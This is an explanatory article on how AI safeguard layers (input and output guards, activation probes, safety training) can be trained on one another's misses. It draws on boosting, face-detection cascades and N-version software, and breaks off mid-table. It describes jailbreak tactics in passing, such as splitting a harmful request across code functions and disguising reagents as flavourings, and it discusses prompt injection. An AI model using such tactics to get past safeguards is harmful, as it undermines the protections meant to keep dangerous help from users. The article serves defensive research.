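# Training each AI safeguard layer on the attacks that defeated the others

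## What the method is and what it is meant to achieve

Companies that offer large language models to the public want the models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons or breaking into computer systems. They train the models to refuse, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past this training. Developers therefore add separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, and small detectors that read its internal state. Each safeguard that can stop a harmful request or answer is a layer. Several layers form a stack, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer.

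How much a stack of safeguards improves on its best layer depends on whether the layers fail on different inputs. Developers can encourage this by training each layer on attacks that got past the others. They can train the layers in sequence, much as boosting trains each new classifier mainly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, or they can repeatedly attack the assembled stack and retrain after each round. If this works, each layer blocks some attacks that the others miss. However, attackers may switch to inputs that no layer has trained on.

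### One request on its way through the stack

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A separate model, called an input guard, classifies the prompt before the chatbot answers and can block it. If the guard misses it, the next layer is the chatbot's own safety training. If the chatbot complies anyway, an output guard classifies the answer as it appears and can cut it off. A probe may run at the same time. This is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that works on the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. These layers would probably stop the nerve-agent question early if the user asked it in plain words.

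A user can break a harmful question into fragments, scatter them across the functions of a computer program, and tell the chatbot to put them together and call every reagent a "food flavouring" in its reply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes both tricks among the attacks that still worked against the first generation of guards around its Claude models. The input guard receives harmless-looking code, and the output guard receives harmless-looking text about flavourings. Each guard checks only half of the conversation, and the harm is apparent only when the halves are read together, so both miss the attack for much the same reason. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, a guard that reads the output together with the prompt that produced it.

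Other developers' stacks look similar. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, safety classifiers (some of which run on activations) and offline detection of abuse. Offline detection can get an account banned, but it comes too late to stop the harmful answer, so it isn't a layer in the sense used here.

### Which attacks each layer trains on

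"Train the layers on attacks" can mean at least three different things.

In own-miss training, developers attack one layer and retrain it on the attacks it missed. *WARD* (2026) does this for a guard that protects web-browsing agents against prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page to hijack the agent. An attacker model gets up to five attempts per example to write an injection that the current guard misses, and the guard then trains on the successful injections. The training loop does not check whether another layer would have stopped the same injection.

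Cross-miss training selects attacks by what the other layers missed. *Peer Pressure* (2026) comes close to it.

An attacker model learns to rewrite harmful requests so that a target model complies, while a guard in front of the target learns to detect the rewrites. The target stays frozen. The attack success rate fell from 36.0% to 4.6%. The method differs from *WARD* in that the guard trains largely on prompts chosen for their effect on the target.

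Shared-pool training collects the attacks that beat the whole stack and trains every layer on all of them. Each item in the pool is a residual attack, one that nothing currently stops, so no effort goes into attacks that some layer already catches. Training layers on the same attacks risks giving them the same blind spots, though this isn't inevitable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's account, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on about a quarter of the data used to train their external classifiers. The probe's scores on jailbreak attempts still correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The parallel is loose because the training data came from a synthetic pipeline, not a pool of successful attacks. Probes read activations and external classifiers read text, and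 these inputs are different enough that sharing training data may matter less than one would guess.

OpenAI takes the opposite approach in at least one area. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training protects against mistakes that would spread through common data, including ones nobody has noticed, while cross-miss training gives up some of that separation to repair overlaps that testing has already found.

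### The arithmetic of joint misses

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of layered defences that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply, so two layers that each miss a tenth of attacks should together miss a hundredth. This holds only if the layers fail independently.

The general rule needs no such assumption. Let $m_1$ be the first layer's miss rate, the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and let $m_{2|1}$ be the second layer's conditional miss rate, its miss rate on the inputs that the first has already missed. The joint miss rate, the share that both miss, is then

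$$J = m_1 \times m_{2|1}.$$

This is just the definition of conditional probability. A third layer multiplies the result by its own miss rate on what the first two both missed, and so on. The rule assumes that any layer can block on its own. But in Cunningham and colleagues' production system, the external classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe has flagged, so whatever the probe fails to flag gets past both.

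A second form brings in the layers' overall miss rates. Score each attack 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that catches it. The phi coefficient, $\varphi$, is the ordinary correlation between two such columns of ones and zeros: the excess of the joint miss rate over the independent prediction, $J - m_1 m_2$, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranged, that gives

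$$J = m_1 m_2 + \varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, start from the same identity in measuring a seven-layer stack.

If two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and their misses are independent, $\varphi$ is 0 and both layers miss the same 10 attacks, a joint miss rate of 0.01. If $\varphi$ is 0.5 instead, the square root is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 55 attacks get through both layers. The second layer's conditional miss rate is then 0.55, which means it stops less than half of the attacks that get past the first.

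Numbers like these occur in practice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that check AI agents' actions, using 560 actions that should have been blocked and no adaptive attacker. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a $\varphi$ of about 0.43. When Yang paired one of these judges with a layer of fixed text-matching rules that missed 13.4%, both missed 1.3%, about what independence predicts.

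Cross-miss training targets the 55 attacks that both layers miss. Suppose the second layer trains on the first layer's 100 misses until it misses only 20 of them. Its conditional miss rate is then 0.2 and the joint miss rate is 0.02. If its overall miss rate is still 0.1, $\varphi$ drops to about 0.11, but the layer has become worse on the 900 attacks that the first layer catches, missing 80 of them instead of 45. If it still misses only 45 of those, its overall miss rate falls to 0.065 and $\varphi$ is about 0.18. The second outcome is better despite the higher correlation, because the layer misses fewer attacks overall and the joint miss rate is the same.

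### Why low correlation is not the goal

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Suppose the first layer's miss rate stays at 0.1, while the second layer's falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and the joint miss rate falls from 0.03 to 0.018. Out of 1,000 attacks, 18 now get through both layers instead of 30. Yet $\varphi$ rises from about 0.22 to 0.38, so choosing the stack with the lower correlation would mean choosing the worse one. The correlation rises because the second layer used to miss 70 attacks that the first caught and now misses only 2 of those, which leaves nearly all its remaining misses shared with the first layer.

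Correlation can also rise without any change in the stack's safety. Yang added a pack of cloud-security rules to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. The additional actions it caught were ones the judges already caught, in most cases all of them, so the pack stopped nothing that had been getting past any set of three judges. On the test set where the pack made most of its difference, the rule layer's $\varphi$ with one judge rose from 0.18 to 0.27. Training a layer on its own misses risks the same result, a measurable improvement in the layer that doesn't make the stack safer.

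Unequal miss rates cause a further problem, because they put a ceiling on $\varphi$. For $m_1 \le m_2$, Yang gives the maximum as

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{m_1(1-m_2)}{m_2(1-m_1)}}.$$

With rates of 0.02 and 0.1, the maximum $\varphi$ is about 0.43, so the 0.38 in the example above is close to the maximum. Between two equally strong layers, a $\varphi$ of 0.38 would indicate a much weaker dependence between their failures.

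A correlated layer can still be well worth having. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that adding a second layer lowers attack success by $m_1(1 - m_{2|1})$, which is positive whenever the new layer stops anything that the old one let through. Tracking correlation helps to diagnose why a joint miss rate fell, since it can fall because one layer got better at everything, which ordinary training would also achieve. Comparing the conditional miss rate and $\varphi$ with the layers' separate rates helps to show whether each layer has begun to catch what the other misses.

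### Displacement

So far the attacks have stood still, and attackers don't. Suppose training has brought the joint miss rate down to 0.02, and attackers then find a new form of prompt that gets past both layers 40% of the time. If half of all attempts switch to the new form, the overall joint rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.21,$$

almost four times the 0.055 from before the training. This is displacement: attackers move to inputs outside what the layers were trained on, once the known gaps are closed. It hits the correlation too. If each layer misses 40% of the new form, and always the same 40%, $\varphi$ over all attempts jumps from 0.11 to about 0.79 without any change to either layer.

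In this example, the gap existed before the training, and the attackers' search exposed it. Retraining can also create a gap, for instance when a layer loses an old skill while learning a new one. The success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, but running the new attack against a saved copy of the old stack is. *DARWIN* (2026), which develops an attacker and a guard in alternation, includes a similar comparison. An attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the stage when the attacker had only 50, so that earlier guard had large gaps that the earlier attacks had not exposed. Training partly carried over to unfamiliar attacks. On attack families kept out of training, attack success fell from 54% against the early guard to 26% against the latest one, which is still high.

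Displacement can still help the defender, because the new attacks may be less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, through two jailbreaks that fragment the request and disguise the output. Accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker pushed into such formats therefore gets a less capable assistant. But the gap between the two results suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

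### What counts as success

Three outcomes, each measured before and after retraining, show whether the method worked in a given case.

The first measure is the joint miss rate on known attacks, which shows whether the repairs worked. It has to be read at a fixed rate of false refusals, meaning harmless requests that the stack blocks or the model declines, because a stack that refuses everything has a joint miss rate of zero. Extra layers can lower the miss rate but also raise false refusals, since a single layer is enough to stop a request, whether it is an attack or harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their classifiers' thresholds to a common refusal rate before comparing them, usually 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

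Next is the correlation of failures, measured by $\varphi$ and the conditional miss rate. Measuring it requires giving the layers the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed show why attacking each layer separately and comparing which harmful goals the attacker achieved does not measure this correlation. The prompt that beats one layer may be one that the other would have caught, so an attacker can achieve every goal against each of two layers even if they never miss the same prompt.

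The last outcome is how often a fresh adaptive attack, optimised against the current defence, succeeds on the retrained stack. Neither old attacks nor the attacker that supplied the training data can substitute for it. *FORK* (2026) trains a guardrail and an attacker in turns, and each newly trained attacker did somewhat better against the current guardrail than its predecessor had. In one round, attack success rose from 31.2% to 35.9%, though these figures come from the training examples and don't estimate performance on new cases. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports fixed and adaptive tests separately. The fixed test is a set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an attacker model that contributed nothing to training, while the adaptive test uses attackers that adjust over several turns. Both are run on the model without its production classifiers, so they measure only one layer. Only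 end-to-end red teaming, which attacks the assembled stack, measures this outcome directly.

Any such result needs to state how many attempts the attacker was allowed, because that number makes a great difference. In OpenAI's adaptive test, the model succeeds only if it withstands all $n$ attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 13 tries for a better than even chance of at least one success at a joint miss rate of 0.055. The attacker would need 35 tries at a rate of 0.02, and 2 tries with the new form from the displacement example.

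## Boosting and detection cascades

Training classifiers on the mistakes of earlier classifiers is much older than language models. It began in the late 1980s, when the computer scientists Kearns and Valiant asked whether one can always turn a learning algorithm that does slightly better than guessing into one that is as accurate as desired. Kearns argued that running the algorithm many times and letting the resulting classifiers vote would not achieve this. The algorithm may produce nearly the same classifier every time, in which case the vote repeats the same mistakes.

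Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that a learning algorithm that does only slightly better than chance can be turned into an arbitrarily accurate one. His method, the first boosting algorithm, changes the training examples between runs so that a copy of the previous classifier would be useless.

### Three classifiers and a vote

Suppose the algorithm produces classifiers that are wrong on a share $e$ of whatever examples it trains on. The construction has four steps.

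1. The first classifier trains on ordinary examples.
2. For the second classifier, a coin toss decides whether the next training example is one that the first gets right or one that it gets wrong. The first classifier is therefore right exactly half the time on this mix, and the algorithm has to find something else to do better than guessing.
3. The third classifier trains only on examples where the first two disagree.
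4. On a new input the three vote, which means that the third decides whenever the first two disagree.

If each classifier errs on at most a share $e$ of its own training mix, the vote errs on at most

$$3e^2 - 2e^3$$

of ordinary examples. For $e = 0.3$ this is 0.27 − 0.054 = 0.216. Three classifiers with independent errors would do exactly as well: the chance that at least two of them are wrong is $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$, which is the same expression. So Schapire gets the benefit of independence without having to assume it.

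For example, suppose the first classifier gets 300 of 1,000 ordinary examples wrong. The second classifier's training mix splits the weight equally between those 300 and the other 700. If the second classifier gets 30% of each group wrong, it misses 90 of the 300 and 210 of the 700, and the first two classifiers disagree on 420 examples. If the third gets 30% of those 420 wrong, the majority vote is wrong on those 126 and on the 90 that the first two both missed, for a total of 216 errors.

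The second classifier's errors could also fall unevenly across the two groups and still make up 30% of its training mix:

| Share of the first classifier's errors that the second repeats | All errors of the second | Errors common to both | $\varphi$ | Errors after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 380 | 30 | −0.38 | 216 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 0 | 216 |
| 50% | 220 | 150 | 0.44 | 216 |

The vote's error rate is the same each time because when the first two classifiers share fewer errors, they disagree more often, and the third classifier gets 30% of those disagreements wrong. Boosting can therefore work well even when the first two classifiers' errors are substantially correlated.

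Any layer in a safeguard stack can block an attack without a vote, so the first row is much better than the last. If all 1,000 examples are attacks, two layers let 30 through in the first row and 150 in the last. Schapire's third step, which trains on examples where the first two layers disagree, doesn't suit a stack, because one of those layers already blocks any such attack. A third layer would do better to train on attacks that both missed. The second step carries over more easily, although a stack's second layer can train on an even larger share of the first layer's misses than the roughly one half that a coin toss gives.

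Schapire then applies the construction to its own output. Combining three classifiers with an error of 0.216, each built from three weaker ones, gives an error of about 0.12, and one more level gives about 0.04 from 27 weak classifiers. This depends on the strong assumption that the algorithm can beat chance on every mix of examples, however odd. The examples can also be hard to find. If the first classifier errs on 1% of them, finding one mistake takes about 100 draws on average. Red teams have the same problem, because each improvement in a stack makes the next residual attack harder to find.

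### What AdaBoost decorrelates

AdaBoost, a later algorithm by Freund and Schapire, keeps all the examples and gives each one a weight. In round $t$ a new classifier trains on the weighted examples. Its error $\varepsilon_t$ is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong, with all the weights adding up to 1. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of every example that the classifier got right by

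$$\beta_t = \frac{\varepsilon_t}{1-\varepsilon_t}$$

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The examples it got wrong thereby gain in relative weight. In the final vote, each classifier counts with weight $\alpha_t = \ln(1/\beta_t)$. That is about 2.2 for a classifier with an error of 0.1, about 0.2 for one with an error of 0.45, and zero for one that does no better than chance.

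When $\varepsilon_t = 0.3$, as before, the examples that the classifier got right have a total weight of 0.7, and multiplying by $\beta_t = 3/7$ reduces this to 0.3. The examples it got wrong also have a total weight of 0.3. After rescaling, each group has half the weight, so the classifier is right exactly half the time under the new weights. The same happens for any error rate between 0 and 1. A new classifier that copied the old one's answers, or reversed them, would therefore do no better than chance under the new weights.

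AdaBoost decorrelates classifiers in exactly this sense, which applies only to the latest classifier under the new weights. Later rounds change the weights again, so an older classifier can recover some of its advantage. The condition also does not guarantee that two classifiers fail on different inputs in ordinary use, since all three rows of the table above satisfy it, with $\varphi$ ranging from −0.38 to 0.44.

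The task also gets harder from round to round. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) used AdaBoost to pick visual features for recognising faces, one per round. The features from the early rounds had error rates between 0.1 and 0.3, and those from later rounds between 0.4 and 0.5. The usual bound on AdaBoost's training error shrinks more slowly when these error rates are higher. Each round multiplies the bound by $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$, so 50 rounds at an error of 0.3 bring it down to about 0.013, while 50 rounds at 0.45 only bring it to 0.78. In the experiments in *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011), most of the improvement likewise came from the first few added classifiers, although boosted decision trees kept improving noticeably up to about 25 classifiers.

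### A face detector that trains on its own false alarms

Viola and Jones also built a face detector that is much closer to a safeguard stack. It checks small windows of an image at many positions and sizes. Nearly all of these windows contain no face, so the detector passes each one through a series of stages, called a cascade, and discards it as soon as one stage rejects it. A window counts as a face only if every stage accepts it.

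Each stage is a small AdaBoost classifier with its threshold set so that it rejects almost no faces. A first stage with two features could keep essentially all the faces in a validation set while rejecting 60% of the non-faces. The full detector has 38 stages and about 6,000 features, but on a hard test set it evaluated an average of only 10 features per window, because the first two stages rejected most windows.

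Viola and Jones trained each stage after the first to reject the non-faces that all the earlier stages had let through. Every stage trained on the same 4,916 faces and their mirror images, along with up to 10,000 non-faces. For the first stage, they drew the non-faces at random from 9,544 images without faces, which contained about 350 million windows. For each later stage, they ran the unfinished cascade over those images and collected its false positives, the windows it still classified as faces.

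This made the later stages' task harder, and Viola and Jones note that at a given detection rate the deeper stages pass more non-faces. They compensated by adding features to each stage until it met its targets. The first five stages have 1, 10, 25, 25 and 50 features.

On a test set of 130 new images with 507 faces, the detector found 91.4% of the faces at a setting that produced 50 false positives in 75 million windows. Training on false positives therefore carried over to unseen images, although nobody had designed those images to fool the detector.

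Viola and Jones then trained two more detectors in a similar way and let the three vote. Detection rose from 91.4% to 92.1% at 50 false positives and from 76.1% to 81.1% at 10, but at 167 the vote did slightly worse than the single detector. They attributed the modest gain to correlated errors, though they don't report measuring the correlation. Each stage within a cascade had trained on what the other stages let through, but the three detectors had not trained on one another's errors, and combining them helped much less than combining stages.

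### Reading the cascade as a safeguard stack

The cascade is analogous to a stack of safeguards, with attacks in place of non-faces and harmless requests in place of faces. A stage that passes a non-face corresponds to a layer that misses an attack, and a stage that rejects a face corresponds to a layer that refuses a harmless request.

Suppose there are ten stages, each of which keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and passes 30% of the non-faces that reach it. The whole cascade keeps

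$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

of the faces and passes

$$0.30^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

of the non-faces, about 6 in a million. As a stack, it would have a joint miss rate of 6 in a million with layers that individually look poor.

The rates multiply because each is a share of what the earlier stages passed, as in the rule $J = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$. This holds whether or not the stages' errors are independent. If the second stage were an exact copy of the first, it too would pass 30% of randomly chosen non-faces, but it would pass 100% of those that reached it, and the pair would be no better than the first stage alone. Each new stage therefore has to be trained to meet the 30% target on non-faces that are increasingly hard to reject.

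Training examples also run short. After ten such stages, a pool of 350 million non-faces would yield only about 2,000 false positives, and Viola and Jones wanted 10,000 for each stage. They could easily get more windows by scanning more photographs, but new jailbreaks are harder to get because a person or an attacker model has to invent them.

False refusals also add up across layers. Ten layers that each refuse 1% of the harmless requests reaching them would together refuse nearly 10%, which is too many for any chatbot. To keep the total to 0.1%, the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues usually compared their classifiers, each layer could refuse only about 0.01%. At that setting, it is far harder for a layer to miss only 30% of the attacks that reach it, so production systems probably can't rely on multiplying such miss rates across anything like ten layers.

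The comparison also breaks down because most windows in a photograph should be rejected, while most requests to a chatbot are harmless. Rejecting windows early saves most of the computation, but harmless requests would have to pass every layer. Cunningham and colleagues' probe therefore reverses the cascade and passes on only what it flags. Attacks are then the rare items that every stage must recognise, as faces are in a photograph. If each of two such stages recognises 99% of the attacks that reach it, together they catch 98%, less than either would alone, but the second stage clears many of the first one's false alarms. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, require such stages to have an extremely high detection rate with only a modest false-positive rate. Ordinary training aims for low overall error instead.

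### An opponent who can only reweight

AI safeguards face inputs chosen by an attacker, unlike detection cascades that process photographs. Boosting does have a version of an opponent, however, which shows quite precisely how far its guarantee extends.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, describe boosting as a zero-sum game on a table of mistakes. Each row is a classifier and each column is an input, with a 1 where the classifier gets the input wrong and a 0 where it gets it right. One player, the boosting algorithm, weights the inputs to make the error as large as possible. The other player, the learner, picks classifiers to make it as small as possible.

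Here is a small table of this kind, with a fourth input that the players don't know about at first:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With only the first three inputs, the opponent's best choice is to weight them equally, which gives every classifier an error of a third. Putting more weight on input 1 raises classifier A's error but lowers B's and C's. If A, B and C vote with equal weight, only one of them is wrong on each input, so the majority is always right.

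Von Neumann's minmax theorem makes this general. Under the theorem, the highest error the opponent can force by choosing weights equals the lowest error the other player can guarantee by mixing classifiers. Suppose that for every weighting of the inputs, some classifier has an error of at most $1/2 - \gamma$, where $\gamma > 0$. Then some single mixture of classifiers has less than half its voting weight wrong on each input, so its weighted majority is right on all of them. Freund and Schapire show that boosting finds such a mixture by playing the game repeatedly.

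This guarantee is useful against attackers who change tactics, because it holds for every input in the table and therefore for any mixture of them. Suppose attackers switch from role-play prompts to prompts in code. If the table contains all the prompts they use of both kinds, and the vote is right on every one, the attackers gain nothing by switching. The same is true of a stack in which at least one layer blocks each prompt.

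The fourth column adds an input that all three classifiers get wrong. The opponent can put all the weight on it and force an error of 1 however the votes are weighted, so only a new classifier can help. The opponent in boosting can't do this, because it can reweight the inputs in the table but not add to them. In practice, as Freund and Schapire point out, the table contains only a labelled training set, not all possible inputs. Standard learning theory extends the result to new inputs by assuming that they come from the same source as the training set. Someone searching for a jailbreak is looking for inputs that break that assumption.

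Displacement adds columns to the table. Developers can also add columns by attacking the stack themselves and training on what gets through, and the guarantee then covers the added columns. EGUARD, which fits guards to earlier misses, and boosted adversarial training for image classifiers both apply boosting where an attacker picks the inputs, so both are limited by a guarantee that covers only attacks already in the table. How well either can work depends on how closely an attacker's next attacks resemble those, which boosting theory does not predict.

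### The inputs that remain may be mislabelled

Boosting has another weakness, which appears even without an attacker. It concentrates on examples that classifiers keep getting wrong, and some of those count as errors only because they are mislabeled. If every AdaBoost classifier has an error of 0.3, the weight of a mislabeled example that they all count as an error grows by a factor of 7/3 per round relative to an example they all get right. After five rounds, it weighs about 69 times as much.

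Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared boosting with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the data without regard to earlier mistakes. Boosting was the most accurate method when there was little or no label noise, but bagging was much better when noise was substantial. In the experiments in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, bagging was also more resilient to noise.

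In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2008) gave a harsher theoretical result for a broad class of boosting algorithms, those that minimise a convex penalty on the voters' errors. The class includes AdaBoost, according to the journal version (Long and Servedio, 2010). For any such algorithm and any nonzero rate of random label flips, they constructed a simple data set that the algorithm learns well from clean labels but can't learn to better than 50% accuracy from noisy ones. They also showed that stopping early or limiting the voting weights does not avoid the problem.

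This worst-case result uses a data set built to defeat the algorithm, so it doesn't imply that boosting collapses on ordinary noisy data. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the type of model the boosters fit, a weighted sum with a cut-off, and not to the penalty or the algorithm. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a stack in which any layer can block, because such a stack is not a weighted sum of votes, but the problem of bad labels becoming concentrated still applies.

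Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests labelled harmful are in fact harmless. The first layer misses 10% of the 9,900 real attacks, or 990, and correctly lets the 100 harmless requests through. Mislabelled requests then make up 9% of its apparent misses. A second layer that misses 20% of the remaining attacks lets through 198 of them and the same 100 harmless requests, which raises the mislabelled share to 34%. After a third layer with the same miss rate, the share is about 72%. A fourth layer trained on what remains would mostly learn to refuse harmless requests.

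Bad labels also distort the measurements. Suppose two layers each miss 2% of real attacks, independently of each other, and 1% of the "attacks" in the test set are harmless. Both layers always let the harmless requests through, and these count as joint misses, so the measured $\varphi$ is about 0.33 when the true value is 0. The measured joint miss rate also can't fall below 1% unless the layers refuse requests they should allow.

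Viola and Jones largely avoided this problem by checking by hand that the 9,544 images contained no faces, so any window the cascade classified as a face was almost certainly a real mistake. Developers can similarly read the apparent misses before training on them, which takes about a day for the 298 left after two layers. This helps less with borderline requests, such as a detailed question about how nerve agents act on the body. A toxicology student and a poisoner could both ask it, and careful reviewers may disagree on how to label it. Such requests also tend to get past several good layers, and boosting would give them more weight each time, even if nobody had decided whether the model should answer them.

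## Separately written software and the effect of shared debugging

Boosting makes classifiers differ by changing what each one trains on. Engineers of safety-critical software tried a simpler method called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. Nobody deliberately makes the versions differ. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes, and the usual analysis assumed that the versions fail independently. Cost long limited the method to a few specialised fields, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

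### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with students at two universities, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California. Each student wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with the others. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. They drew a new set for every version, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

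The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. In fact this happened on 1,255:

| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

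The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

In their counts, the average version failed on about 702 inputs and the average pair failed together on about 13, so a second version cut failures by a factor of more than 50. If the versions had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together on only about 0.4 inputs, a reduction by a factor of nearly 2,000. Some pairs did far worse than the average. One of the Virginia versions failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California versions failed on all 323 of those inputs.

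Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Three points lie on a line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. But the same mistake does not always lead to the same failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results at limited precision. This made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made versions fail together only eight times.

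The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not hold for other applications. They didn't conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

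### Why independent teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, showed that programs written by teams with no influence on each other can still fail on the same inputs, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$, the probability that a newly written version fails on it. Two teams working independently then both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this is

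$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

which is just the definition of variance rearranged. The first term is what independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, so on average the pair does no better than that, and it only does as well if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose versions fail with probability 0.02 on half the inputs and never on the other half. The mean failure rate is 0.01, so independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.0001. The true rate is 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0002, twice as high, because any input that defeats the first version must come from the difficult half. If versions instead fail with probability 0.2 on 5% of inputs and never on the rest, the mean is still 0.01 but the joint rate is 0.002, or 20 times the prediction. When failures are rare, the correlation coefficient can stay small even if joint failures are well above the prediction.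 In the half-and-half example, $\varphi$ is only about 0.01 although the joint rate is twice what independence predicts.

A prompt's difficulty is the chance that a safeguard layer built in a certain way misses it. Difficulty seems to matter in practice. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, differences in how readily the undefended model produced each harmful behaviour accounted for 71% of the association between the non-guard layers. Training layers separately, as OpenAI does for biology, does not address prompts that are hard for all of them.

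### Making one layer strong where another is weak

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, so that an input can be difficult for one and easy for the other. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean failure rates under the two methods, the joint rate becomes

$$J = m_A m_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

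Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method A has the difficulties from the half-and-half example, and versions written with method B fail with probability 0.02 on A's easy half and never on A's difficult half. Each version fails 1% of the time, but an A version and a B version never fail together. A weaker contrast also lowers the joint failure rate. If B versions fail with probability 0.005 on A's difficult half and 0.015 on A's easy half, the joint rate is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.00005, half the rate under independence.

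Mixing methods is fairly safe even when nobody knows the difficulties. Since $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative, $E[\theta_A\theta_B]$ can't exceed the average of $E[\theta_A^2]$ and $E[\theta_B^2]$. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than all-A and all-B pairs do on average, though it can be worse than the better of the two.

Training one layer on another's misses is an attempt to make the covariance negative. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call this "tailored diversity" and recommend it for layered defences, with each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. They contrast it with the approach behind most designs they surveyed, where designers required different methods and hoped that the weaknesses would differ.

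Cross-miss training also falls outside Littlewood and Miller's model, which still assumes that the teams work independently. The second layer trains on the attacks that one particular first layer missed, including some that another training run of that layer would have caught. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does "Diversity" in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, add a term to the formula for influences that affect both developments. For each input, the term is positive if whatever makes one version more likely to fail also makes the other more likely to fail, and negative if it makes the other less likely to fail. They prove that if the term is negative for every input, linked development produces a more reliable pair than the same two developments carried out separately. They also mention that earlier researchers on software testing found it hard to imagine a way of choosing tests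 that would have this effect. Cross-miss training seems to be one, because an accidental gap in the first layer adds examples to the second layer's training set. Whether the term is negative depends on how the second layer performs on similar prompts as well as on the examples themselves.

### Debugging with shared and separate tests

Shared-pool training gives every layer the same red-team data. The closest equivalent in software is debugging all versions with the same test suite. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) compares this with giving each version its own suite. The analysis is mathematical and assumes that testers notice every failure and that programmers completely remove its cause.

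If the two suites are drawn independently, the versions' failures on any given input remain independent after debugging. If both versions get the same suite, the chance that both fail on input $x$ becomes

$$\zeta(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_T\big(\xi(x,T)\big).$$

Here $\xi(x,T)$ is the probability that a version still fails on $x$ after debugging with suite $T$, and $\zeta(x)$ is its average over all the suites testers might have drawn. The extra variance arises because a suite that happens to miss an input misses it for both versions.

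To see how much this matters, suppose that versions initially fail on every input with probability 0.02 and that a suite leads to the repair of half of all inputs, chosen at random:

| Debugging | Failure rate of each version | Both fail | Second fails when the first does |
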